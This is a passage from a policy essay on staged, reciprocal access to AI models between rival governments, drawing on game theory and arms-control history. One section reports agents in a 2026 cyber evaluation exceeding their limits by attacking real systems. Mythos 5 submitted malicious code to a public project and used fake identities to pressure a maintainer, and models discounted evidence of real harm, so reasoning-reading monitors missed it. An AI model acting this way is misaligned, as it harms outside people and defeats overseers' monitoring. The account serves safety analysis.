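This kind of testing is neither reciprocal nor gradual. Foreign testers get the deepest level of access at once, but they will learn nothing about the next model if its developer keeps it closed. The developer also has no guaranteed chance to correct a foreign government's mistakes before it publishes its results. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies that chance, provided the companies cannot influence the conclusions. Rivals could agree to do this without opening any closed model, and it might make each side's published results more credible to the other.

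### A test that reached real people

In July 2026, UK AISI tested seven AI models as agents, programs that work on their own over many steps. Each agent had to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. The testers had left the internet open so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

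Nine of those ten runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5 (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)). The other was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

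The runs influenced each other, so nine in 43 is not a reliable measure of how often the model misbehaves. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. OpenAI (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. If two rivals tested their models side by side with internet access, one country's model could pick up tools left by the other's.

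On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, the institute's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The institute stopped the runs within about an hour. UK AISI acknowledged several mistakes. It had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran. It had set up some runs wrongly, so that the agent believed there was no solution within the rules. It had also accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

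Anthropic had discovered similar problems a few days earlier. OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It found that Claude models had broken into real systems from a test environment that an outside partner had mistakenly left connected to the internet. UK AISI's test of Mythos 5 started two days after Anthropic stopped its evaluations. Rivals would need a rule requiring each side to warn the other as soon as it halts a test for safety reasons.

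### How testing resumed

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after the incidents. By 31 August it had resumed them on condition that testers commit to new practices, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By default, testers must use a sealed environment with no internet access and check the seal before each evaluation. They must confirm that the task can be solved, tell the model what is off limits, and run a monitor that alerts a person and ends the exercise if the model breaks those limits. Anthropic said it was following the same practices.

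UK AISI tightened its rules, and its staff must now justify any use of the internet in a test. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken further unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, and the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The pause in outside testing was short, probably because both sides wanted the work to continue. Anthropic relies on outside testers to find weaknesses, and the institutes need access to do their job. A rival host might see no need for outside testers, and its domestic critics would have a good argument for never resuming the tests. The new practices depend partly on the testers' honesty, since the testers run the monitor. A host that did not trust the testers could insist on running the test at its own site, but then it could see their questions.

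Later investigations cast doubt on one way of monitoring such tests. Researchers at the British institute replayed the incident in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

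Anthropic (2026) reached a similar view of its own incidents. In July, it had described them as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. After a fuller study, it concluded that the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that the internet was real. Its tests also found that monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the reasoning as well. A visitor running a rival's model should therefore watch what the model does on the network and not rely on its written explanations.

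The incidents also led Anthropic to give METR far more access than outside testers usually get. Under their agreement, which runs for eight weeks and can be extended, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information. While assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found some that its first search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident. A schedule that withdraws access after every failure could discourage this kind of investigation.

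UK AISI told OpenAI about the incident on 3 August, six days after discovering it, and published its report the next day. Such an accident would be much more dangerous between rivals. If Chinese evaluators had been running an American model in Beijing with its safeguards off, and it had attacked an American software project through Tor, anyone who managed to trace the attack would have found Chinese government computers at the other end. Washington could reasonably have taken it for a deliberate operation, and six days would have been a long time to wait for an explanation. Two rivals would be wise to keep such tests off the internet entirely and to let the host cut the connection to its model at any moment.

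## Why might small steps build trust, and when would they fail to?

The governments that have tested American models were already on friendly terms with the companies, but rivals would have to build trust as they went. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic argument for doing this in stages. He imagined two parties who each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other pays too. Whoever pays second has a reason to keep the money, and fear of this can prevent any agreement. If they pay in many small instalments, each risks only one instalment at a time and can stop as soon as the other does.

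A schedule of access opens a model in stages, which limits what the host can lose at each step. But trust will grow only if the rival's conduct at the small steps is evidence of how it would behave at the large ones.

### How much trust a clean step adds

Suppose that state A is considering a large step, such as white-box access to an unreleased model. If state B uses the access honestly and reciprocates, A gains 2. If B exploits it, A loses 8. These numbers are invented, and only their ratio matters. Let p be A's trust, meaning the probability that B is trustworthy, and assume that an untrustworthy B would certainly exploit a step this large. A should go ahead only if

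2p − 8(1 − p) > 0, so p > 8/10.

A's trust starts at 0.6. If A took the large step straight away, it would lose an average of 2, because 2 × 0.6 − 8 × 0.4 = −2.

A therefore tries smaller steps first. Assume that a trustworthy B never cheats, that an untrustworthy B cheats at each small step with probability q, and that A notices any cheating. After a clean step, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

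new p = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

If an untrustworthy B would cheat half the time on each small step, one step without cheating raises A's trust to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.75. A second raises it to about 0.86, and A can then take the large step. If each small step has a tenth of the large one's stakes, and A stops at the first sign of cheating, A gains an average of 0.46 from the whole sequence, compared with an average loss of 2 from taking the large step immediately.

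Now suppose an untrustworthy B is patient. It wants the bigger prize, so it cheats at a small step only 5 per cent of the time. One clean step then raises A's trust only to 0.61, and A would need 20 clean steps in a row to get past 0.8. If each step lasted 20 working days, this would take more than a year and a half, and the host might well have replaced the model by then.

B's record looks the same in both cases, but A can learn much less from it in the second, because good behaviour is informative only when a cheat would have been tempted to behave badly. This is a serious problem for the mildest step, filtered queries to a released model. If Chinese companies already distil such models on the scale that Anthropic alleges, Beijing would have little reason to abuse a small official test, and a perfect record at that step should hardly change an American official's mind.

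A must also be able to detect cheating. If an untrustworthy B cheats half the time but A notices only two cases in five, a step that looks clean raises A's trust from 0.6 to 0.65, not 0.75. If A notices nothing, its trust should stay at 0.6 however many steps pass. A host can detect almost no cheating once the visitor has taken the answers home.

Trust in a government can also fall when its leadership changes. Suppose there is a one in four chance that a change of leadership has made B's record irrelevant, which would return A's trust to 0.6. A's overall trust then falls from 0.86 to 0.79, just below the threshold. However, Jane Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), as New Books Network summarises it, argues that uncertainty caused by leadership transitions or social unrest can make arms control possible.

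### Stakes that would tempt a cheat

If very small steps reveal little and very large ones are too dangerous, the useful ones lie somewhere in between. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd concludes that trustworthy states can reassure each other with such steps if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for mutual cooperation. They can then make gestures that an untrustworthy state would find too risky to imitate.

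Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain the two-round game that Kydd developed from this idea. Each player is either benign or hostile and does not know which the other is. In each round, both choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, with these payoffs:

| Outcome for the player | Benign player | Hostile player |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
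| Player defects, other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| Player cooperates, other defects | −1 | −1 |

The first round's payoffs are multiplied by a number α, which sets its stakes relative to the second round. Let t be the chance that the other player is benign. Suppose benign players cooperate in the first round and continue only with partners who also cooperated.

A hostile player who defects at once earns 2αt on average. One who cooperates first and defects later earns t(α + 2) − (1 − t)α. Defecting at once is at least as good when

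α ≥ 2t.

A benign player who cooperates earns t(2α + 2) − (1 − t)α, while one who defects in the first round earns αt. Cooperating is at least as good when

α(1 − 2t) ≤ 2t.

If t is one third, both conditions hold when the first round's stakes are between two thirds and two times the second round's. Hostile players have a reason to pretend to be benign if the first round's stakes are below this range, and benign players are too afraid to cooperate if the stakes are above it. If t is 0.1, the range shrinks to between 0.20 and 0.25 times the second round's stakes.

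Some range of step sizes would work at every level of trust, so Kydd is optimistic that benign states can always find a way to reassure each other. But when trust is very low, the range is narrow, and no government could measure the stakes of showing a rival its model's logits precisely enough to stay within it. Two benign states could easily choose a step too small to reassure the other or too large for either to accept.

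Kydd also assumes that only hostile states gain from exploiting others, which is doubtful for AI. A government with no wish to harm its rival might still want its companies to copy a better model, or might not try very hard to stop them. Cheating at a test would then be as much a sign of commercial interest as of hostility, and the host would have to decide which of them it was worried about.

With more than two rounds, how fast the stakes rise also matters. In *Starting Small and Commitment*, the economist Joel Watson studies partners who set the stakes together, each unsure of the other's intentions. In the best arrangements, they generally start small and raise the stakes over time. These arrangements quickly distinguish trustworthy partners from untrustworthy ones, and two trustworthy partners can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they were at the start.

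Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, describe what goes wrong if the stakes rise too fast. Their example is a manager who gives a new employee more responsibility after each success. An employee who intends to shirk eventually will wait if an important project is coming soon. A simplified version of their model gives a speed limit. Suppose that honest work earns the employee 1 per unit of stakes in each period, that betrayal earns x per unit and ends the relationship, and that a payoff next period is worth δ times the same payoff now. The employee would rather betray now than wait one period if

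x × (stakes now) ≥ (stakes now) + δx × (stakes next),

or, rearranged, (stakes next) / (stakes now) ≤ (x − 1) / (δx).

If x is 20 and δ is 0.9, the stakes can rise by about 6 per cent per period before waiting becomes the better plan. Even for a much larger x, the limit is about 11 per cent.

Steps of access to an AI model are much less gradual than this. Moving from log-probabilities to activations, or from activations to a copy of the weights, probably multiplies what a rival could gain by cheating. A patient rival would comply fully until it had the weights. A host can't disclose a secret in 6 per cent increments, but it could create smaller steps by raising the query cap slowly, adding one model at a time or lengthening each visit.

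A rival that expects the schedule to collapse soon is less patient, so if it intends to cheat, it would expose itself sooner. With δ at 0.5, the stakes could almost double at each step without giving a cheat a reason to wait. But a rival that expects little future access also has less to lose by cheating, so a fragile schedule would lead more rivals to cheat.

### Making the first move

Under a negotiated schedule, both sides move together. Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, wanted a way to start when neither side would negotiate seriously. Osgood's 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* called this strategy GRIT, usually expanded as "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction". One side makes a series of conciliatory moves and invites the other to respond. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine, lists six of Osgood's rules:

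1. Increase the risk of each move only as far as the opponent has reciprocated.
2. Vary the moves across fields and places, including science, culture and trade as well as weapons.
3. Do not let the opponent predict a move before its announcement.
4. Make moves out of a sincere wish to reduce tension, because insincerity will soon show.
5. Announce each move publicly in advance, as part of a deliberate policy, and explicitly invite a response.
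6. Continue for a considerable time, even if the opponent does not respond at once or tension rises elsewhere.

Osgood also wanted the initiating side to keep its ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack. GRIT's supporters often cite President Kennedy's 1963 moratorium on atmospheric nuclear tests.

To apply GRIT to AI, A might publish the safety results of an unreleased model, then invite B's experts to question an older one, and then offer to work with B to test how useful a newer model would be to terrorists. A would announce each move in advance but would not commit to a fixed sequence, as it would under a schedule. Osgood compared GRIT to courtship, and a schedule is closer to a contract. The two could work in succession, with a few unilateral moves opening the way for negotiations.

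A move safe enough to make without trust may also be easy enough for a hostile state to copy. Osgood relies on persistence to overcome this problem. There is some support for that idea, since even a weak signal adds up if a rival sends it 20 times, but only if a hostile rival would sometimes have failed to send it. A series of press releases about safety would not build trust this way, because a hostile rival could easily issue all of them.

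### Steps that nobody can take back

In *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, Lockwood and Thomas (2002) model two players who can raise their level of cooperation or leave it unchanged but never lower it, much as a host that has opened its model cannot undo that step. Each player benefits from the other's cooperation but is made worse off by its own.

In Lockwood and Thomas's model, neither player can punish a cheat by taking cooperation back. A player can only refuse to go further, so it must always keep some cooperation in reserve. If both moved to full cooperation at once, neither would have anything left to withhold, and each would prefer to let the other move alone. Lockwood and Thomas conclude that cooperation has to rise gradually, and say Schelling was perhaps the first to see this.

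In one of their examples, a player who cooperates at level c while the other cooperates at level d earns d − c²/2. The two would do best together at a level of 1. Suppose each values a payoff in the next period at 80 per cent of the same payoff now. The best path that neither has a reason to abandon begins at 0.4 and then follows

c(next) = 0.4 + c(now)² / 1.6.

This produces levels of 0.40, 0.50, 0.56, 0.59 and 0.62. After ten steps the level is 0.69, and it never passes 0.8. Near full cooperation, a further small step adds almost no joint benefit, while a player can still save a noticeable amount by standing still. More patient players get closer to 1. If the benefits grow linearly up to the maximum, sufficiently patient players can approach full cooperation.

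This implies that complete openness is a poor goal for a single AI model. A's leverage at any moment is what B still wants to see, and once B has A's weights, A has nothing more of that model to withhold. But developers keep producing new models, and each one gives A something new to withhold. Two governments might therefore open an old model fully and still have good reason to behave well, provided both expect the next model to be worth seeing.

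In this example the first step is by far the largest, whereas Watson's partners generally start small. The difference arises because Lockwood and Thomas's players understand each other's incentives perfectly, while Watson's have to find out whom they are dealing with. Rival states face both problems. They would probably do best to start small, move faster once each has passed up a real chance to cheat, and slow down again as less remains to be shown. Neither model covers this combination, so this pattern is only a reasonable guess.

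### Why a known last step is dangerous

If A and B publish a schedule of ten steps, B will have no further access to lose at step 10, so it will cheat if it would gain by cheating. A foresees this and refuses to take step 10. Step 9 is now the last one, and the same reasoning applies to it, then to step 8, and so on back to the first, so cooperation never starts. Lockwood and Thomas note the same effect when two people contribute to a shared project with a fixed final date.

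Cooperation can survive if nobody knows which step will be the last. Crescenzi, Best and Kwon (2010), in *Reciprocity in International Studies*, add that the players must also care enough about the future. Suppose that B gains 2 from each honest step and 5 from cheating once, after which A ends all access. If there is always a probability w of another step, honest behaviour is worth

2 + 2w + 2w² + ... = 2 / (1 − w).

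This is at least 5 when w is 0.6 or more, so B will behave as long as it sees at least a 60 per cent chance of another step each time. A schedule would therefore work better without a final date. The two governments could renew it with each generation of models, or agree on later steps only as they finished earlier ones.

Doubt about the other side's character can also delay unravelling. If A thinks B may be sincerely cooperative, even a selfish B has a reason to protect that reputation until close to the end. The economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson developed this idea in 1982. This incentive helps keep a schedule going, but it also makes the schedule a worse test of character, since a selfish B would behave like a sincere one for most of it.

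Competition in AI could end the exchange sooner. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a large enough lead might give one country a lasting and decisive advantage. If A's leaders believed they were about to gain such a lead, they would put little value on future access to B's models. They might also hide this belief and secretly plan to break off the exchange after a step that B did not know was the last.

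### What happened in the laboratory

Psychologists began testing these ideas with repeated games in which two players choose whether to cooperate. Svenn Lindskold reviewed the experiments relevant to GRIT in *Psychological Bulletin* in 1978 and found broad support for its rules. Players tended to cooperate more, for example, when the other side announced a friendly move and then carried it out.

Other early work favoured stricter reciprocity. Crescenzi and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment by Wilson in which most pairs of male students unknowingly played against one of Wilson's colleagues, who followed one of four fixed strategies. Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, drew the most cooperation. A harsher strategy that punished each defection twice came next. Two softer strategies, which resumed cooperating after two or three rounds of punishment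 whatever the opponent did, drew less than either. This counts against Osgood's advice to continue even when the other side does not respond, although GRIT also depends on public announcements and varied moves.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod then had computer programs play each other. Tit-for-tat beat the 14 other strategies submitted to the first tournament and won again in a second tournament with 63 strategies. A more forgiving version, which punished only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it, but it came 24th in the second. The right amount of forgiveness depends on the opponents, and a government usually has to choose its policy before it knows what kind of opponent it faces.

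Experiments on rising stakes are more directly relevant to a schedule. In *Building rational cooperation on their own*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson describe a 2006 study by two of them. Pairs of students played a cooperation game twice, and a computer decided how to divide a fixed total stake between the two stages. A player could keep tokens or give them to the partner, who received three for each one given. Five sessions, each with 22 students playing 20 rounds, produced 1,100 of these double games. Pairs earned most when about a third of the total was at stake in the first stage and the rest in the second.

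In the follow-up, the players proposed the division themselves and the computer picked one of the two proposals at random. They moved towards nearly the same division, with a 40–60 split earning the most. They also cooperated more under it than players had when the computer imposed it. Two governments might likewise get more from a schedule they designed together than from one a third party imposed, though a game about tokens is weak evidence for this.

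Andreoni and colleagues explain that a smaller first stage attracts cooperation from some players who will defect later. Good conduct in the first stage therefore becomes weaker evidence about the second, even as average earnings rise. This matters to wary governments because the division between stages that produces the highest joint earnings may not best protect an honest player from a large loss.

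Later work has tested longer relationships. Hua and Watson cite a 2019 study by Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, which found that people who knew little about their partners could build trust if they had the option of raising the stakes gradually, and that they chose to do so.

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's game itself. They recruited 321 people, almost all undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations in 18 sessions. Each player learned their own type, benign or hostile, and the chance that their partner was benign (one in three, one in two or two in three). The stakes in the first round ranged from one fifth to twice those in the second.

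The results went in the direction Kydd predicted. At the lowest stakes, fewer than 60 per cent of cooperative first moves came from benign players, so cooperating revealed little about a player's type. At the highest stakes, nearly 85 per cent came from benign players, but few players dared to cooperate. Pairs of benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first had intermediate stakes.

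But benign pairs cooperated much less often than the theory predicts. With all levels of trust combined, at best just over 40 per cent of them cooperated in the second round. Even with high initial trust, the figure peaked at 54 per cent. With low trust, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Many players earned less because they were too suspicious. In one high-trust condition, a benign player would have earned an average of $0.91 by cooperating in the first round, compared with $0.65 by defecting.

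### From students to governments

Yoder and Haynes argue that experienced policymakers may be more rational than students and so may behave more as the theory predicts. They still think that, given their results, optimists must show that leaders would respond better to reassurance. The laboratory also offered conditions favorable to trust that officials deciding whether to open a model would lack. Players knew the exact odds that a partner was benign, saw exactly what the partner had done, risked at most a few dollars, and answered to nobody.

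A government also has to persuade its own public. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2020) reports two survey experiments with Americans about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Costly signals of good intent mainly changed the minds of people who needed reassurance least, which made opinion more polarised. A first step with China completed without violations might likewise encourage supporters of the exchange while opponents dismissed the result as a trick.

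*The social psychology of arms control and reciprocation* (1990) discussed the open problem of how interactions between individuals relate to those between nations. The historical evidence does not settle it. Crescenzi and colleagues cite Dina Zinnes, who argued in 1980 that the evidence for states using reciprocal strategies was mixed, despite how well these strategies perform in games. The experiments are useful for judging which features of a schedule are likely to help, such as stakes that rise from a meaningful first step, but their percentages are not forecasts of what Washington and Beijing would do.

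### When reassurance exposes too much

All of these theories assume that a host can grant a suitable amount of access. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, doubt that such an amount usually exists. A state will accept limits on its rival's weapons only if it can detect cheating, and the rival will accept monitoring only if this does not make it easier to defeat. Inspectors who check that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Sometimes any inspection thorough enough to detect cheating would reveal too much for the inspected state to accept.

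Their model can be reduced to a simple comparison. The monitored state obeys an agreement if

d × R ≥ G,

where d is the chance of detection, R is what the state would lose if caught, and G is its gain from cheating. If R is 10 and G is 3, monitoring has to catch at least 30 per cent of cheating. Suppose that satellites and spies would catch 10 per cent and inspectors 60 per cent. The agreement then needs inspectors. But if the inspectors would also learn enough for their government to profit more from attacking than from keeping the agreement, the host cannot safely let them in.

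Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three settings, which account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. During the Cold War, most agreements between the superpowers covered weapons that each could monitor from outside. The superpowers accepted inspections only in the rare cases where they judged the exposure mild.

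These cases are also a reason not to read too much into a refusal. In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that a state may stay closed to protect itself in a conflict, even when everyone already knows that it is arming. Likewise, a host that will not show its model's activations may be trying to keep its rival from learning how to get past the safeguards, rather than hiding something dangerous about the model's intentions.

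AI models are hard to inspect for military use. Daley draws on a comparison in *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which examines technologies with both civilian and military uses. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to tell apart from civilian buildings. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspecting it may reveal commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. A closed model is more like the fermenter, since the same weights may serve shoppers, programmers and an intelligence agency.

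The best reply is that new tools can provide the evidence without revealing the secret. A Lawfare article points out that human inspectors remember what they see, whereas both sides can check beforehand that a program will record only what the test requires. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes a data centre, verified by both states, that can run computations without revealing private data. The double-blind test of Gemini showed that part of this already works between a company and a friendly evaluator.

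This is much less certain to work against a hostile government. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, questions whether the security assumptions behind secure enclaves are acceptable. Daley wants monitoring systems that separate proof of compliance from everything else and let the inspected side confirm what the systems collected, but calls it a conjecture that this can be done against a state. Better analysis may make matters worse, because a rival could combine harmless-looking reports with satellite images and power use to work out a laboratory's plans, or store the reports until it has a stronger AI to study them. A host that fears this provides less data, so the visitor becomes less certain and asks for more.

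Coe and Vaynman argue that with enough monitoring, states do not need to trust each other at all. This is true only of the steps that the instrument covers, even if the instrument is perfect. If an enclave makes cheating impossible, A learns nothing about B's character from B's good behaviour inside it. After 100 flawless tests, A's trust in B should still be 0.6, and A would be no more justified in giving B a copy of the weights than on the first day.

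## Where did staged openness work in arms control?

Coe and Vaynman found that rivals rarely let each other's inspectors in. Still, a few groups of states have done so gradually, starting with advance notices or courtesy visits. In several of these cases, the deeper step followed a change of leadership, and the record at the earlier step was poor or hardly existed. If small steps build trust, we would instead expect each deeper step to follow a good record at the one before.

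### Military exercises in Europe

A large military exercise can hide preparations for an attack, so each Cold War alliance had reason to worry about the other's manoeuvres. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1 August 1975, the United States, Canada and every European state except Albania took a modest first step by promising 21 days' notice of exercises with more than 25,000 troops, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference* (1986). Giving notice of smaller exercises and inviting observers were voluntary. In the Soviet Union, the measures applied only within 250 kilometres of its European borders. The Final Act was a political promise without legal force.

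An American diplomatic cable, published by Unredacted (2014), described the Soviets as grudging about these measures but quite positive once they had agreed to them. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, praised them in Helsinki, and the state news agency gave them nearly a full page. But later that year, NATO (1975) found only a few clear examples of Warsaw Pact countries carrying out any part of the Final Act. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* described compliance with the exercise measures over the following decade as "spotty to non-existent".

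A schedule that required each step to succeed before the next could begin would have ended there. But the Helsinki states had also agreed to hold regular review meetings. At the Madrid meeting, from November 1980 to September 1983, they decided to negotiate stronger, verifiable measures that would apply as far east as the Ural Mountains. Moscow made this concession about its territory 18 months before Mikhail Gorbachev took power, and in the same month that Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner.

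The new talks opened in Stockholm in January 1984. For the first 18 months, the delegates argued over whether to negotiate declarations, as the Soviet side wanted, or concrete measures. The breakthrough came at the end of August 1986, when Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, travelled to Stockholm to announce that his country would accept inspections on its soil, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks*. The delegates reached agreement about three weeks later.

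| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 21 days, above 25,000 troops | 42 days, from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Observers | Voluntary invitation | Compulsory invitation above 17,000 troops |
| Inspection | None | From the ground or air, with no right of refusal |
| Soviet territory covered | A strip 250 km deep | Everything west of the Urals |

A state could not refuse an inspection, but it had to accept only three a year, each by a different country. It could also still surprise its neighbours to some extent, because if it called an exercise without warning its own troops, it had to give notice only when the exercise began. *Accord at Stockholm*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, nevertheless concluded that no state could now mass its forces without facing prompt inspection. States used their new right to inspect. In August 1988, for example,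 four West German officers spent three days inspecting Soviet and East German troops in East Germany.

NATO had also wanted yearly data on military spending and on the size and location of units, but failed to get it at Stockholm. Some of this came later. On 17 November 1990, the participating states adopted the Vienna Document, which built on the Stockholm measures, according to a later version kept by the Federation of American Scientists. The OSCE, the security organisation that grew out of the Helsinki conference, says that under the 1999 version states also share their defence plans and budgets.

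The preface to Kokeyev's *Verification* (1990), a United Nations research report on Soviet policy, dates a "dramatic change" in Moscow's attitude to the period after 1985. Helsinki's poor record cannot have persuaded anyone that deeper openness was safe. Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, attributes the decision to accept inspections to Gorbachev, his inexperienced foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, and the Soviet diplomat at the talks, who together overcame opposition from the KGB and the military. Hotta finds that the Chernobyl accident in April 1986 was not decisive.

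The earlier steps still mattered, because they gave the new leaders a negotiation to join and Western proposals to accept. Two governments might also gain from a modest exchange about AI, even if it disappoints both of them, as long as they keep meeting. They would need to choose an exchange where cheating does as little lasting harm as failing to announce a military exercise.

Stockholm's inspection rule would also suit a schedule of access. The host could cap tests at three a year and let the visitor choose the dates and which declared models to examine. This would limit what the host reveals without letting it steer every test towards its most harmless model.

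The data exchanges have proved more durable than the inspections. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document*, many states have hosted no physical inspections since 2020, officially because of the pandemic, while electronic data exchanges continued even after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### Measuring nuclear tests

In July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They did not ratify it for 16 years, largely because US officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately from abroad.

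Analysts estimated the size of a distant explosion from the seismic waves it produced. The magnitude m of those waves rises with the yield Y roughly as

m = a + b × log₁₀(Y),

where a depends on the rock around the test site. Suppose that b is 0.75 and that the rock at the Soviet site carries waves so well that the true value of a is 0.3 higher than analysts assume. They will then overestimate every yield by a factor of

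10^(0.3 / 0.75) ≈ 2.5.

A lawful 100-kiloton test would look like a 250-kiloton one, so a state that complied would appear to be cheating. Such errors were central to the dispute in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration accused Moscow of probable violations.

Scientists took the first step towards settling it. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismic stations near each country's main test site. By July, American seismologists were recording near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union had suspended its tests in August 1985, so at first there were no Soviet explosions to measure, but the scientists could study how the local rock carried seismic waves. The Soviet government had also let foreigners bring instruments close to one of its most secret sites.

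The two governments went further in 1988 with the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The Americans used a cable in a hole close to the explosive. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread through the rock, and the wave's speed indicated the yield. Each side could compare this result with its seismic estimates. In June 1990, the two presidents signed new verification rules, and the treaty entered into force that December.

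The experiment is the best evidence here that one step can make the next possible, because it addressed a specific objection to ratification. But it could hardly have happened without political change. *Arms Control without Treaties* (Bunn and Holloway, 1998) describes how talks on a complete test ban failed in 1958–61 and again after the Cuban missile crisis, each time over inspections on the ground. By the time of the experiment, Gorbachev had agreed in Stockholm to accept inspections, and the two countries had signed a treaty abolishing their intermediate-range missiles. A friendlier Soviet government made the experiment possible, but better relations alone would not have settled how to interpret seismic data.

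AI testers have a similar measurement problem, since two teams can reach different conclusions about the same model, as happened with DeepSeek V4. Before either state opened a closed model, both could test the same public model with their own methods and compare the scores. They would learn how much of any later disagreement came from the tests.

### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil both had nuclear plants outside international inspection. In 1983, Argentina revealed that it had secretly built a plant to enrich uranium, a process that can produce fuel for reactors or material for bombs. President Raúl Alfonsín took his Brazilian counterpart, José Sarney, to see the plant at Pilcaniyeu in July 1987. In return, Sarney showed Alfonsín the Brazilian navy's enrichment centre at Aramar in April 1988.

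The visits mainly showed that each civilian leader was willing to expose a secret programme to the other country, probably over the objections of some of his own officers. A president walking through a plant could not tell how much uranium it had produced or what the country had elsewhere. Alfonsín could not have learned from his tour of Aramar, for example, about the deep shaft that Brazil's military had apparently dug for a nuclear test at an air force site. A new Brazilian president, Fernando Collor, publicly closed the shaft in 1990.

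Measurement came next. In November 1990 the two governments agreed on a common system for accounting for nuclear material, and in July 1991 they created a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, or ABACC. Brazilian inspectors examine Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors examine Brazilian ones. They compare what they find with a simple balance:

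expected stock = opening stock + receipts − shipments.

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of material, receives 20 and ships 30, it should hold 90. If inspectors find only 88, the operator has to explain the missing 2 kilograms. In December 1991, the two countries also agreed to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), so that outsiders could check their results.

The joint inspectorate came only four years after the first presidential visit. The sequence looks much like the one in the theory, with each side matching the other's move and then accepting a more demanding check. But the conditions were unusually good. The two countries had settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná river in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, while generals still governed both. Civilian government returned to Argentina in 1983 and to Brazil in 1985, and both new governments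 wanted closer trade. Neither country had a bomb to give up. The visits probably helped two leaders who already wanted better relations overcome resistance at home, but there is less reason to think that they turned enemies into partners.

Washington and Beijing lack most of these advantages, but they could still copy the move from showing each other facilities to counting what was in them. Demonstrating an unreleased model to visiting officials would resemble Sarney's tour of Pilcaniyeu. It might be a useful political gesture, but the visitors would need to run their own tests and see records of the host's computing to know what they had been shown.

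Later experience in Brazil also suggests that inspectors do not always need to see the most secret part of a plant. In 2004, Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant behind panels, saying that it wanted to protect their design. After a dispute, Brazil and the IAEA agreed on arrangements that let inspectors account for the uranium without a full view of the machines. This works because uranium has to enter and leave through pipes that inspectors can monitor. The same kind of accounting would not detect copied model weights, because a host can copy them to another building and still have the originals.

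### More revealing sensors over each other's territory

The nearest parallel to deeper access to a model is the Treaty on Open Skies, which let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another. President Eisenhower had proposed something like it in 1955, but Moscow rejected the plan and shot down an American spy plane in 1960. Satellites then made part of the plan a reality without an agreement, and neither side attacked the other's satellites. Bunn and Holloway explain that the Soviet Union had put the first satellite into orbit over other countries in 1957, so it could hardly object when American satellites passed overhead.

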